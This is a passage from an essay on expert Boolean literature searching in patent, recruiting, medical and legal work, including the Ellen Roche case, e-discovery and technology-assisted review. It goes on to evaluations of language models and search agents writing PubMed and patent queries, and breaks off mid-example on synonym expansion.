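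Their queries would look familiar to a Dialog searcher. *Interactive query expansion for professional search applications* (Russell-Rose, Gooch and Kruschwitz, 2021) reproduces a 12-line patent search strategy that appears to be for a rodent poison that people and pets won't eat. One block finds rodent baits by their patent classification code or by words such as "rat" and "bait". The searcher then requires a word for repelling and a word for humans, pets or other animals that the poison isn't meant for. A separate branch catches patents that name a bittering agent without mentioning pets. The searcher also included "adversive", presumably because some inventors write it for "aversive".

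Recruiters also need to anticipate other people's wording. One string that Russell-Rose and Chamberlain collected for *Searching for talent* lists about 20 ways people reveal that they want a new job, such as "open to", "in transition" and "new opportunities", and includes no job title or skill. Four fifths of the recruiters in the study reused old queries or templates at least sometimes, but only 5% would share theirs in a public forum, because a good string gives them a small advantage over competitors.

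Many of these people still search on behalf of others. In *Information search in a professional context*, Verberne, He and colleagues (2019) collected descriptions of 56 search tasks from professionals. Respondents mentioned searching for somebody else in 22 of them, and the researchers raised the count to 40 by assuming that library specialists usually do so. The sample was small and included many librarians, so it can't show how common the practice is, only that the old division of labour survives. One respondent passed all the relevant papers to the person who had asked for them, who then sifted them.

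### Costly misses, audits and reading everything

A patent searcher who overlooks an earlier invention may expose a client to a lawsuit, and a medical reviewer who overlooks a trial may distort the advice doctors receive. The health and patent groups therefore cared most about recall, while the recruiters and legal researchers cared most about precision and recent results.

But the fear of missing something is a reason to search thoroughly by whatever method works, not a reason to prefer Boolean queries. The Boolean searches in the STAIRS study found only a fifth of the relevant documents. Recruiters can miss a good candidate as long as they find another, yet they still rated Boolean logic above every other feature.

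The need to audit searches explains more. Patent analysts and health specialists rated relevance ranking as the least important feature for writing queries. Health specialists also cared more than the other groups about exporting their search history, which they often have to publish. Russell-Rose and colleagues conclude that these two groups want searches they can repeat and defend. The respondents rated features without giving reasons, so this is an interpretation, but it fits how Boolean search and relevance ranking work. Anyone with access to the database can run a published Boolean query and work out why it matched one record and not another, but nobody outside NLM could do the same for a ranking that depends on past users' clicks.

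Even a Boolean search is only roughly repeatable, because the database grows and indexers change headings and sometimes revise old records. A second searcher can allow for much of this by limiting the dates, but may not get exactly the same list.

Ranking also matters less to someone who has to read the whole result set. Half of the health specialists examined between 75 and 500 results. Most results in such searches are useless. *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies Built Using a Text‐Mining Word Frequency* (Dullea, Carrigan and colleagues, 2026) reports that precision was generally below 5% at HIQA, an Irish state agency that reviews medical evidence. In a review of a type of radiotherapy, the librarian's MEDLINE search returned about 145 records for each study that the review included, a precision of 0.69%.

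A team willing to read that much could also read the top 5,000 records of a ranked list, but it would have to justify stopping at 5,000. A Boolean search needs no such cutoff because it returns only the records that match the query. The query may put the boundary in the wrong place, as it did for the paper on "wrong doses" in the nursing example, but the searcher can state exactly where the boundary is.

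Patent analysts don't always read every result. Their median was 100, and Russell-Rose and colleagues suggest that some searches end as soon as the analyst finds one document that defeats a patent. The analyst may still have to show a client how thorough the search was, particularly if it found no such document.

None of these explanations fits recruiters well. They examined a median of 30 results per query, and half considered a search finished when they had found a specific result. They also used ranking. When choosing a result to open, 56% started with the one that looked most relevant, and 28% opened the first.

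A more likely reason is the time recruiters lose reading the wrong profiles. Reading 30 profiles at five minutes each takes two and a half hours. A vacancy often has firm conditions, such as a certificate or a city, which a ranked engine may treat as preferences. AND lets the recruiter require them. The job boards also support Boolean queries but offer little help with synonyms, so recruiters have to supply them. The recruiters answered before language models could suggest candidates from a job description, so many may have changed their habits since.

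### The death of Ellen Roche

In medicine, the death of Ellen Roche became the standard argument for expert searching. Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who worked at Johns Hopkins, volunteered in 2001 for a study there of how the airways relax. She inhaled hexamethonium, an old blood-pressure drug, and died that June. The lead researcher, Alkis Togias, had cited four earlier studies, with only 20 patients in total, as evidence that inhaling the drug was safe. A reaction that affects one person in seven would not appear in a group of 20 about 5% of the time.

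The Office for Human Research Protections, the federal office that protects people in medical research, visited Hopkins in July. In its letter to the institution (2001), it concluded that neither the researchers nor the ethics committee had obtained published reports linking hexamethonium to lung damage. It described this information as "readily available via routine MEDLINE and Internet database searches" and noted that recent textbooks on lung disease also covered it.

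Testing Treatments' *Could checking the evidence first have prevented a death?* repeats a Baltimore Sun account in which Togias made "a good-faith effort" but relied on a few sources, including PubMed. PubMed then went back only to 1966, so it didn't include the 1950s articles that contained the warnings.

The two accounts support different lessons. If the evidence was only in the 1950s articles, the search needed somebody who knew where PubMed's coverage ended and where to look next. If a routine MEDLINE search would have found it, a careful beginner might have found it too. Both accounts may be partly right. According to the same article, later publications cited the old reports, so a MEDLINE search could have led to them indirectly.

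The search was also just one of many failures. The chemical's label restricted it to laboratory use. The consent form called it a "medication", without mentioning that regulators had not approved it or that it might damage the lungs. The first volunteer to inhale it had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days, but the researchers gave it to others before those symptoms cleared and before reporting them. The ethics committee had not discussed the study at a full meeting. An inspector from the FDA (2001), the US drug regulator, noted that nobody had filed the application required before testing the drug on people.

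No search of published work could have revealed all of the risk. Togias's main evidence of safety was a 1978 study at the University of California, San Francisco. After Roche died, the university announced that two volunteers in that study had fallen ill, one seriously, and that the researchers had not reported the illnesses, according to California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn’t Report Outcomes in Research Similar to Johns Hopkins*.

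The federal office agreed with Hopkins's investigators that the hexamethonium phase of the study had most likely caused Roche's death, and it suspended Hopkins's authorisation to do research on people. It did not claim that a better search would have saved her. The dean of the medical school told PBS, in *research halt*, that doctors did not truly understand how she had died.

In *The Blame Game*, Quint (2001) told the professional searchers who read *Searcher* that a young woman had died "because of a poor literature search". The evidence supports a weaker claim, that a better search would probably have turned up a warning. Somebody would still have had to act on it, and these researchers had already carried on after a warning from their first volunteer.

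In September 2003 the US Medical Library Association adopted the policy statement *Role of Expert Searching in Health Sciences Libraries*. It described expert searching as a mediated process and a core skill of health librarians. The abilities it lists are close to the six skills of the Boolean era, but also include finding older and unpublished literature and recognising one's own limits. Librarians could cite the statement to their employers, but it couldn't oblige a hospital or an ethics committee to employ a searcher.

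### Peer review for search strategies

A searcher can check a colleague's written strategy line by line, ideally before anyone has spent weeks reading the results. The Canadian information specialists Margaret Sampson and Jessie McGowan worked with colleagues to develop a six-element checklist for this review, called PRESS (Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies). The examples here are based on the nursing search from the 1980s.

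| What the reviewer checks | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Translation of the research question | A required block for nurses excludes papers on "ward staff" |
| Boolean and proximity operators | The searcher typed AND between two synonyms |
| Subject headings | The heading "Fatigue" is missing |
| Text words | No term covers "wrong doses" |
| Spelling, syntax and line numbers | The last line combines the wrong two sets |
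| Limits and filters | The searcher limited the results to English without a reason |

Errors in published Boolean searches are common. Svarre and Russell-Rose (2022) report in *Think outside the search box* that Sampson and McGowan examined 63 published MEDLINE strategies and found at least one error in more than 90% of them. The errors included misspellings, bad truncation and references to the wrong line. In Sampson and McGowan's 2006 paper, 83% of the strategies had an error that could lower recall. More than a decade later, Salvador-Oliván and colleagues (2019) checked 137 systematic reviews and found errors in 93%.

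An error in one line doesn't always lose a study, because another line may catch the same record. Russell-Rose and colleagues happen to print an example, in a strategy on acupuncture for children with attention deficit disorder. The line meant to catch authors' own words reads `accupunct$`, with a double c, so it matches only records that contain the same misspelling. The line above it uses subject headings and would still find articles that indexers had labelled correctly. The strategy comes from an earlier paper, and somebody may have introduced the misspelling when copying it.

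Svarre and Russell-Rose blame errors on the format as well as the searchers. Brackets are hard to follow in a long string, and the database can't detect when a misplaced one has changed the meaning. Many specialists draft strategies in a word processor, which may "correct" a truncated word or turn straight quotation marks into curly ones that some databases misread. All 14 Danish research librarians in their experiment felt secure or very secure with Boolean operators, but confidence doesn't prevent typing errors, which is the main reason to have a colleague check the strategy.

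It is less clear how much PRESS improves the final review. The 2015 version draws partly on a survey and discussion forums for searchers, which can show what experts consider important but not how many studies a review would miss without the checklist.

At HIQA, a staff librarian writes the search strategy and a librarian from the national health service reviews it using PRESS. Dullea and colleagues compared those MEDLINE searches in 12 reviews with searches by two outside librarians, who could use only terms suggested by a text-mining tool and had no PRESS review. The in-house searches generally found more of the studies that the reviews eventually included. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of peer review, because the outside librarians knew the topics less well and the in-house searches had helped determine which studies were included.

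In one exceptional case, a review of tools for costing disease outbreaks, the in-house search found 58% of the included studies, although two experienced librarians had approved it. With the same tool and instructions, one outside librarian found 84% and the other 39%. The in-house search therefore missed at least a quarter of the studies even though they were in MEDLINE. All three librarians who wrote searches had more than 20 years of experience, and the gap between their results resembles the low agreement among Dialog searchers in the 1980s.

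Rethlefsen and colleagues (2015) studied systematic reviews in leading general internal medicine journals and found that those with a librarian co-author reported their searches better. The same year, Jonathan Koffel published a survey of review authors in which he found that teams with a librarian used more of the recommended search methods.

Neither study shows that the librarian caused the difference. A careful or well-funded team may be more likely to recruit a librarian and would have searched better anyway. Rethlefsen and colleagues also measured reporting, and a librarian who writes the methods section will describe the search in full, but a fully described search can still miss half the evidence.

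### Why lawyers moved to ranking

The legal researchers in the survey mostly look for laws and precedents, and a handful of good cases is usually enough. But in discovery, which takes place before a US trial, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests, so its lawyers need to find as many as they reasonably can.

Lawyers used to find relevant documents by picking keywords and reading everything that matched. In the US government's case against the tobacco companies, they ran Boolean queries over 18 million White House emails and got about 200,000 possible matches. It took 25 people six months to read them, according to Oard, Baron and colleagues (2010) in *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*.

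The authors helped to run the TREC Legal Track, which tested alternatives from 2006 onwards. Most of the tests used almost seven million documents from tobacco litigation. The organisers wrote fictional lawsuits with requests for documents, and two lawyers negotiated a Boolean query for each request. For studies of how indoor air affects health, the lawyer for the defendant proposed `"health effect!" w/10 "air quality"`, which requires the two phrases to be within ten words of each other. The lawyer for the other side wanted any kind of research that mentioned either air quality or health. They settled on this:

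`(scien! OR stud! OR research) AND ("air quality" w/15 health)`

Research teams then ran ranked searches for the same requests. In 2006 no ranked system did substantially better on average than the negotiated queries. A human expert who could revise searches beat both, despite a limit of 100 submitted documents per request. In 2007 the organisers looked harder for missed documents and found that the negotiated queries had retrieved at most 22% of the relevant ones, with a precision of 29%. Every ranked system still did worse when it returned the same number of documents.

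The result changed in 2008, when the requests were broader. Seven of the ten teams had at least one ranked search with higher recall than the Boolean query when both returned the same number of documents. But each team also had to decide how many documents to return, and the organisers scored that choice with F1, a measure that is high only if precision and recall are both high. This proved harder than ranking the documents. Only five teams beat the Boolean queries on F1, and the best average score was 0.2 out of 1.

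The negotiators had written their queries without seeing the documents, so these results don't show how well Boolean experts can do when they revise their queries. Oard and colleagues called the experience "rather humbling" for researchers who had expected modern ranking to quickly outperform Boolean search.

A second test allowed teams to consult a senior lawyer for up to ten hours about what counted as relevant. Four teams searched for documents on the marketing of cigarettes in shops. The team that used the most time with the lawyer, about eight hours, found 62% of the relevant documents, and the others each found less than 20%. All four had precision above 70%. Four teams are too few to prove that the conversations caused the difference, but the result suggests that the interview still matters when software does most of the searching.

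By then, some teams were using what lawyers came to call technology-assisted review. In its usual form, lawyers label a set of documents as relevant or not. A classifier learns which words and other features separate the two groups, then scores the rest of the collection. The lawyers label another batch, often the documents with the highest scores, and the classifier updates its ranking. They stop when further batches contain few relevant documents, and may then check a sample of the documents they are about to discard. This method requires reviewers to recognize relevant documents but not to write queries.

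The study lawyers cited most was *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review*, by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack (2011). They reanalysed five requests from the 2009 track, which used emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The technology-assisted searches averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, compared with 59% and 32% for the human reviewers. They required people to read only about 2% of the documents.

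The comparison favoured the technology in some ways. Grossman and Cormack chose the work of two particularly successful teams, one of which Cormack had led. Teams could also appeal against the reviewers' labels, and they had little reason to appeal against mistakes that helped them. The study compared the technology with human reading, not Boolean search, and one of the two teams relied heavily on rules that people had written. Still, the study undermined the main objection to letting software choose, which was the belief that reading everything is the safest method.

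Judges were meanwhile coming to trust keywords less. In 2004 a federal court in Washington praised "the glory of electronic information" because a computer could find words in seconds. Four years later, in *United States v. O'Keefe*, a magistrate judge there wrote that lawyers and judges who assessed search terms without expert evidence would "go where angels fear to tread". In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe*, decided the same year, the defendants had used 70 keywords to filter out confidential legal documents but accidentally handed over 165 of them. They couldn't explain how they had chosen or tested the keywords, and the judge ruled that they had lost the right to keep the documents confidential.

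In 2009 Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, criticised lawyers for designing keyword searches "in the dark, by the seat of the pants". In 2012 he wrote the first US opinion to approve technology-assisted review, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a case with about three million emails. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), he called it "black letter law" that courts would permit the method if the party producing the documents wanted to use it. The High Court in London approved the method in *Pyrrho v. MWB* in 2016.

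Courts had allowed lawyers to use technology-assisted review, but in *Hyles v. New York City* (2016) the plaintiff asked Judge Peck to make the city use it. Peck thought it was generally the better method but let the city keep its keywords, because the party that produces the documents is best placed to choose how to search them. Lawyers therefore still use Boolean queries in discovery, often to reduce a collection before applying technology-assisted review.

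### Rules and budgets

Comparing law with other professions helps narrow down why those professions kept Boolean searching. Discovery lawyers also faced serious consequences for missing documents, suspicious opponents and huge amounts of reading, but those pressures pushed them towards ranking. The reading was the largest expense, and in the US the party that produces the documents normally pays for it, so a client saved money by adopting a classifier. Courts have only ever required a search to be reasonable, not perfect, and a lawyer can use samples and measured results to show that it was, even without being able to explain every document's score.

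Lawyers also have the whole collection on their own computers. A medical reviewer usually searches several databases that belong to other organisations, and can't run a classifier over records that those organisations won't release in bulk, so the reviewer first has to retrieve a set with a query. Systematic reviewers use classifiers mainly at the next stage, to help sift the records that a Boolean search has retrieved.

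In medicine, the PRISMA reporting guideline, which many journals require authors to follow, has since 2020 called for the full search strategy for every database. The US Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards for systematic reviews go further, recommending that teams plan the search with a trained librarian or information specialist and have an independent one review it. Both do more to keep the skill in practice than the Medical Library Association's statement could, because a team that ignores them may have trouble publishing its review or getting a guideline committee to trust it.

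The US Patent and Trademark Office's manual also instructs examiners to document their searches in the application's file, including the text queries they ran. Most of the patent analysts in the survey worked for clients inside their own organisation, where the pressure is more commercial. The company pays for 12 hours of searching because a lawsuit or a worthless patent would cost far more.

Public money pays for much of the searching in medicine. Eastaugh, Still and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Evidence Synthesis*, describe a meeting of 131 information specialists, nearly all from the UK. Of these, 83 worked for universities, 20 for the National Health Service and only 11 in industry. In an earlier survey the paper cites, specialists took an average of 5.4 hours, and up to 75, to translate a finished search strategy for use in other databases.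 The specialists at the meeting wanted to automate repetitive work like this, but worried that they couldn't reproduce or explain what AI tools did.

Search specialists' jobs depend on funders and employers continuing to pay for their time. Many work alone or in very small teams, according to Eastaugh and colleagues, so a single budget cut can leave an institution with nobody to write or review a search strategy. Recruiters have even less protection, since no journal or regulator asks to see their queries. They can stop writing Boolean strings as soon as a job site guesses what they want well enough to find candidates they like.

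## Can language models do the expert searcher's work?

Language models can write Boolean queries, so a review team could still have a written search strategy without employing anyone to write it. In 2023 the models' queries missed most of the relevant studies. By late 2026, specially trained models had roughly matched experts on some collections. In a small test, a search agent (a language model that repeatedly runs queries, reads the results and revises its queries) had found nearly every study. Almost all of these tests start from a question people have already defined, and count how many documents from an expert-made list the query retrieves.

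### ChatGPT's first queries

The first large test began within two months of ChatGPT's release. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?*, gave ChatGPT the titles of published medical reviews and asked it for PubMed queries. They tested it on CLEF TAR, a collection of 72 reviews of diagnostic tests, and the Seed Collection, which has 40 topics from information specialists. When the prompt contained only instructions and the title, recall was at most 13% on CLEF TAR and 5% on the Seed Collection. Adding one good example query raised recall to 50% and 13%. The experts' queries achieved 83% and 74%.

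ChatGPT also handled the controlled vocabulary badly. With its best prompt, 55% of the MeSH headings it produced did not exist. An intermediary in the 1980s looked headings up in a printed book, but ChatGPT could only write phrases that resembled headings. The researchers found no strong link between invented headings and poor results. This may be because searchers usually join headings to ordinary words with OR, so a heading that does not exist adds nothing to the results.

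Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation*, repeated the experiment with several newer models, and their best average recall on CLEF TAR was 15%. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, traced most of the difference from the 2023 results to broken queries. A query with an unclosed bracket may retrieve nothing, which counts as zero recall. The 2023 team had discarded such queries and asked for new ones, while the 2024 team ran whatever the model produced. In the 2025 rerun, a program checked each query and, if it was broken, asked the model for another, up to 20 times. With the same GPT-3.5 version and prompt, recall rose from 14% to 51%. The rerun is the fairer comparison because a human searcher would also fix a missing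 bracket.

The rerun covered ten models. OpenAI's o1 did best, with recall of 65% on CLEF TAR and 58% on the Seed Collection, compared with 84% and 72% for the experts. On CLEF TAR, 11% of the records o1 retrieved were relevant, compared with 2% for the experts, so part of the gap in recall may come from narrower searching, as Salton argued about the STAIRS paralegals.

Although GPT-4 is newer than GPT-3.5, it had lower recall with every prompt that asked for a new query. In a search on rabies vaccines, GPT-4 and two smaller models produced queries with valid syntax, but the queries required each record to mention "systematic review" or "meta-analysis". This was the wrong filter because a team writing a systematic review needs the original studies, not other people's reviews of them.

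The rerun also tested an automated version of pearl growing. The model took a study already known to be relevant, listed terms from it, sorted them by type and built a query. With the best starting study for each topic, GPT-3.5 reached 64% recall on the Seed Collection, though a searcher can't know in advance which study will work best. Joining the queries from all the starting studies with OR removed the need to choose and raised recall to 74%, slightly above the experts, but only about one in 5,000 of the records retrieved was relevant.

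### Seventeen percent, and what lies behind it

A review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, with searches up to October 2025, found much worse results than o1's. It identified 18 studies that compared a total of 22 search tools with human strategies (Adam, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search*). Median recall was 17% and median precision was 7%, but recall ranged from 0% to 97%, so the median is a poor guide to any particular tool's recall.

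Klerings (2025), in *Large Language Models in der systematischen Literaturrecherche*, helps explain the range. In one evidence map she summarises, general models working from a prompt averaged between 4% and 32% recall. Two pilot studies trained models further on thousands of examples and reached 97% and 92% recall, but with precision of 0.03% and 0.15%, so someone would have to read about 3,300 and 670 records respectively to find each relevant one. Human strategies had a median recall of 88% and a precision of 2%, or about 50 records for each relevant one. A tool can raise its recall by retrieving more of the database, so the 97% at the top of the range is not necessarily a good result.

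Models did better at checking strategies than at writing them. In one experiment that Klerings describes, researchers put typing errors and wrong combinations of lines into six search strategies. The models found 75% to 93% of the errors, compared with 93% for human reviewers. But when the researchers asked for corrected strategies, ChatGPT produced two that would run, Claude produced one and Gemini produced none. In another test, ChatGPT noticed when someone had removed an entire concept from a strategy, but nobody measured whether the terms it suggested would have restored the lost recall. Errors inserted on purpose may also be easier to spot than real ones.

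In other studies, researchers asked the tools for a list of papers instead of a search query. ChatGPT on its own named 4% to 14% of the relevant studies and often invented references. Elicit and Consensus, which search databases of academic papers, averaged 20% to 44%. In two evaluations, Elicit also found a few relevant papers that the original systematic searches had missed, as a second searcher using Dialog in the 1980s often would have.

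### Training a model on what its queries find

Models can learn what an expert query looks like from examples, but no example is perfect, and most published queries contain errors. In *AutoBool*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on the results of its own queries. They collected 32,794 medical reviews for training and counted the studies cited in each review's results section as relevant. For each review's title, the model wrote four queries, which a program ran on PubMed and scored. Training then made the model more likely to write queries like the higher-scoring ones.

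A query gained or lost 10 points for its format and another 10 for whether it ran. A working query that found at least one relevant study then earned:

`10 × recall + 10 × recall × log101(1 + 100 × precision)`

The logarithm is 0 when precision is 0% and 1 when it is 100%, but it rises fastest at the low end, where most systematic searches are. A query with 80% recall and 5% precision scores 8 points for recall and 3.1 for precision, a total of 11.1. Doubling the precision to 10% raises the total to 12.2. If the narrower query also loses half of the relevant studies it had found, the total falls to 6.1, because the formula multiplies the points for precision by recall.

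This training raised the average recall of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 35% with its best prompt to 70% on 1,000 reviews published after the model's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's much larger o3 reached 69% without special training. The design of the reward mattered a good deal, since rewarding recall alone produced only 64%, and rewarding a standard score that combines recall and precision produced 37%.

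On the two older collections, Wang and colleagues could compare AutoBool with experts:

| Collection | Query writer | Recall | Records retrieved, mean | Searches with recall above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEF TAR | Experts | 85% | 14,327 | 79% |
| CLEF TAR | AutoBool | 84% | 818 | 51% |
| Seed Collection | Experts | 72% | 1,417 | 25% |
| Seed Collection | AutoBool | 68% | 827 | 35% |

On CLEF TAR, AutoBool nearly matched the experts' average recall over 72 searches with about a seventeenth of the reading. But a review team runs only one search, so it also matters how often a search finds nearly all the relevant studies. The experts found over 90% of them in about four searches out of five, and AutoBool did so in about half. A minority of the experts' searches did badly and pulled down their average. The typical reduction in reading may also be smaller than the average suggests, since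 a few enormous expert searches could account for much of the mean.

Results differed on the Seed Collection, where the experts had higher average recall and more of their searches passed 80% recall. AutoBool passed 90% more often, but its ten-point lead was only four searches out of 40. It also saved much less reading there, retrieving a little over half as many records as the experts.

AutoBool did best on subjects with distinctive names, such as the eye disease keratoconus. It did poorly with words that have many uses, such as "validation" and "algorithm". A human searcher would find those hard too, but could ask the client what kind of validation the review covered.

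Computer science databases share no equivalent of MeSH, and a model given a simple prompt wrote poor queries in that field. Achkar, Gollub and Potthast (2026), in *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science*, gave GPT-4.1 Mini the titles and aims of 1,212 reviews. The model's Boolean queries averaged 10% recall, compared with 34% for simplified versions of the experts' queries. A search using embeddings reached 70% recall within its first 1,000 results. The comparison put the experts at a disadvantage, because simplifying their queries removed features specific to the original databases. The collection was also small and contained only documents that at least one of the reviews had cited. Still, asking a machine that can match documents by meaning to write a Boolean query may waste some of that ability.

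### Japanese patent searches

Tests on medical searches usually judge one query at a time, but a patent searcher writes a sequence of queries. The Japan Patent Office sends some of its searching to registered search organisations, whose reports become public once examination begins. Each report lists the queries, the number of hits and the earlier patents the searcher cited. For *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback*, Kawano, Marusaki and colleagues (2026) turned 38,397 of these reports into search strategies that a computer could rerun.

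One report, on an antenna, has five lines. They are translated here, with the Patent Office's codes replaced by descriptions:

1. Four technical categories, all required: 147
2. Two antenna classification codes, both required, minus line 1: 7
3. Two of the categories AND "horizontal polarisation", minus lines 1 and 2: 76
4. One category AND "reflection" AND "horizontal polarisation", minus lines 1 to 3: 120
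5. "Reflection" AND "horizontal polarisation" AND "combining", minus lines 1 to 4: 195

The searcher starts with a strict combination of categories, then tries other approaches that rely less on categories and more on the inventors' own words. Each line excludes the patents found by earlier lines, so the searcher never has to read a patent twice. The five sets contain 545 patents in total, and the two the searcher cited came from lines 2 and 3.

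Recall alone would miss the point of this strategy. A single broad query might retrieve both patents among 20,000 others, which would be no use to anyone. Kawano and colleagues therefore also recorded the size of the smallest set in which each cited patent appeared. In the example, these sizes are 7 and 76. The table gives the results for 356 reports that they had kept out of training:

| Query writer | Recall | Median smallest set | Cited patents in a set of under 100 |
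|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 96.6% | 282 | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompt only | 97.4% | 995 | 10% |
| Same model, trained on whole strategies | 99.2% | 129.5 | 44% |
| Same model, trained line by line | 87.5% | 48.5 | 55% |

With just a prompt, the model found slightly more of the cited patents than the experts' strategies did, but its result sets were much larger. Showing it examples cut its recall to 79%. The team suspected that it had copied the form of expert queries without learning how to search.

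Both kinds of training used the results of the model's own searches. In the first, the team scored complete strategies and trained the model to prefer the better of two strategies for the same patent application. A strategy scored well if it found the cited patents in small sets, and lost points for broken lines or running past ten lines. This version had the highest recall, and its median set was less than half the size of the experts'.

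In the second, each line earned credit separately. A line got credit only if it kept a cited patent that an earlier line had found and put it in a smaller set. The value of a set of *h* patents was:

`1 / (1 + (h / 100)²)`

A set of 300 scores 0.1 and a set of 50 scores 0.8. If line 1 finds a cited patent in a set of 300 and line 2 finds it in a set of 50, line 2's reward is 0.7 divided by the number of cited patents. The first line to find a patent gets no reward, so the model can start with a broad search without penalty. But it has little incentive to keep looking for new patents, which probably explains why this version found fewer.

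The trained models did not learn to search like the experts. Experts subtracted an earlier set of results in 65% of their search lines and used a patent classification in 39%. The model trained line by line subtracted a set in only 4% of its lines and used a classification in 2%, and mostly added more words instead. Subtracting a set that contains a cited patent removes that patent from the new line, so the line gets no credit for finding it. Training therefore didn't reward the model for subtracting earlier sets, which human searchers do to avoid reading the same results twice.

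The comparison with experts is less favourable to the models than the median sets suggest. The measure counts only the best set for each cited patent, not everything a person would have to read. Twenty similar queries could produce a small set while repeatedly showing the reader many of the same patents. The line-by-line model usually wrote the maximum of 20 lines, whereas the median expert report had ten. It also received the technical areas to search from the expert's report, so it did not have to choose them.

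In other ways, the models had the harder task. The experts saw the hit count for each line before writing the next, while the models wrote the whole strategy before running any of it. The experts were also looking for relevant patents beyond the ones they finally cited, so some of their lines served purposes that the scoring didn't measure.

### Agents that test their own queries

An expert rarely writes a good strategy without trying parts of it first. Tay predicted that language models would reach expert level by working the same way. They would run a first query, compare the results with the inclusion criteria, look for gaps, and test each revision against studies already known to be relevant.

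Nowak, Sadowska and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Workflow for Developing High-Sensitivity PubMed Search Strategies for Evidence Synthesis*, built something close to this at the company Evidence Prime. Their agent receives only a review's eligibility criteria, the rules for which studies to include. It selects which criteria to search for and leaves the rest for people to apply when they read the results. It then searches PubMed and Semantic Scholar for promising studies, takes words and MeSH headings from them, and drafts, runs and revises queries. The workflow includes a separate step for critiquing the draft. The agent also has a library of tested filters, ready-made sets of search terms for purposes such as finding clinical trials.

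The team tested the agent on 13 published reviews and reported the results in November 2026. The agent's queries found 287 (98.6%) of the 291 included studies that were in PubMed. They also retrieved 52,402 other records, about 183 for each included study found. That is a lot of reading, though the librarian's Irish radiotherapy search returned about 145 records for each included study.

The result is much better than the 2023 figures, but it comes from the agent's developers and covers only 13 reviews. These were a validation set, which developers can consult while they adjust a system, and Nowak and colleagues were still running the test on reviews they had kept aside. All four missed studies came from three of the reviews, so a team could do noticeably worse than the average on some subjects. The reviews were also already published, so an agent that searches Semantic Scholar could in principle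 find one of them, along with its list of included studies.

It is also unclear how much the agent gained from testing its queries. It worked from eligibility criteria, which contain far more information than the titles given to ChatGPT and AutoBool, and it used filters that already incorporate human expertise. Separating these effects would require running the same agent with each part removed in turn.

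A librarian can also put expert practice into an agent directly. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, Tay describes writing instructions and tools for Claude and Codex, two agents that can run code. The agent looks terms up in MeSH instead of guessing them, to avoid invented headings. It also tests parts of the search strategy in PubMed, while separate code ensures it doesn't skip important checks. A log records each step and the reason for it, so another searcher can review the work.

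After more than 50 hours of testing, Tay doesn't think the agent beats the best experts. But it can match or improve on many of the steps Tay would take, and it checks and records them more consistently. Tay therefore now finds the agent hard to improve, but suspects that a team of specialist searchers and programmers could make it much better. Tay compares the approach with the expert systems of earlier decades, which tried to capture professional judgement in fixed rules. Unlike those systems, the new agents can depart from the planned steps when a search goes wrong.

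### Finding one answer on the open web

On the open web, agents have already overtaken people on one well-known test, OpenAI's BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions about subjects such as history, science and entertainment. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers aimed for answers that are hard to find but short and easy to check. They made sure that another person couldn't find the answer within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent also failed.

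*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that people with ordinary web search solved 30% of BrowseComp questions, even though they had to try for at least two hours before giving up. When OpenAI released the test in April 2025, a newer version of Deep Research solved about half, and later models have scored much higher. An agent can open hundreds of pages without getting bored, which helps when the answer depends on checking many candidates.

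A model may also have seen the answer during training. It can then guess first and search only for confirmation, as the model in Tay's library test did when it looked up the ExecuComp dataset by name. *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 new questions to reduce this effect. People solved 31% of them and took about as long as they did on BrowseComp. If a model does much worse on the new questions than on BrowseComp, it's probably because it relied on memory for BrowseComp, not because the new questions are harder.

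BrowseComp tests persistence and the ability to revise a search, but it is a poor test of recall because each question has one answer and the agent can stop when it finds it. Someone reviewing a drug's side effects has to keep looking after finding one study that answers the question.

### Synonyms in library search tools

Most students and researchers will encounter machine-written Boolean queries through a library search box. Primo Research Assistant turns a question into ten versions of a Boolean query, runs them and summarises the top five results. Galbreath, England and Johnson (2025), in *AI-Infused Discovery Environments*, compared it with searches by librarians at Washington State University. They judged 46.3% of the tool's results relevant and 45.6% of the librarians', and concluded that it was neither a clear advance nor a decline. Its summaries were mostly helpful but sometimes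 misrepresented how a source related to the topic. The university's libraries have since begun a usability study with students and staff to help decide whether to adopt the tool.

The test used questions that people had typed into the library's search without getting any results. Tay points out that a tool that rewrites questions helps most with these. The researchers also judged five results per question from the tool but ten from the librarians, which favours the tool if its best results are at the top. Several large publishers were missing from the tool's trial version, which put it at a disadvantage.

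Only 7.2% of the tool's results also appeared in the librarians' searches. Tay thinks this suggests that the questions were easy, with so many relevant documents that two searches could each find good but different ones. That may be right, but low overlap is weak evidence for it, because experienced Dialog searchers also found mostly different records for the same question, and no one took that to mean their questions were easy.

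Tay also argues that a model can make results worse by adding synonyms. Extra terms joined by OR retrieve more documents, but many library systems then rank them with a word-counting formula such as BM25. A document that matches several loose synonyms can rank above one that uses the searcher's own words.

The hospital file of 1,024 notices shows how this can happen. Someone searches for `medication errors`. Notice A, on tired nurses, contains "medication" twice, at 6 points each, and "error" twice, at 4 points each, so it scores 20. Now suppose a model expands the query to this:

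`(medication OR drug) AND (error OR incident OR safety)`

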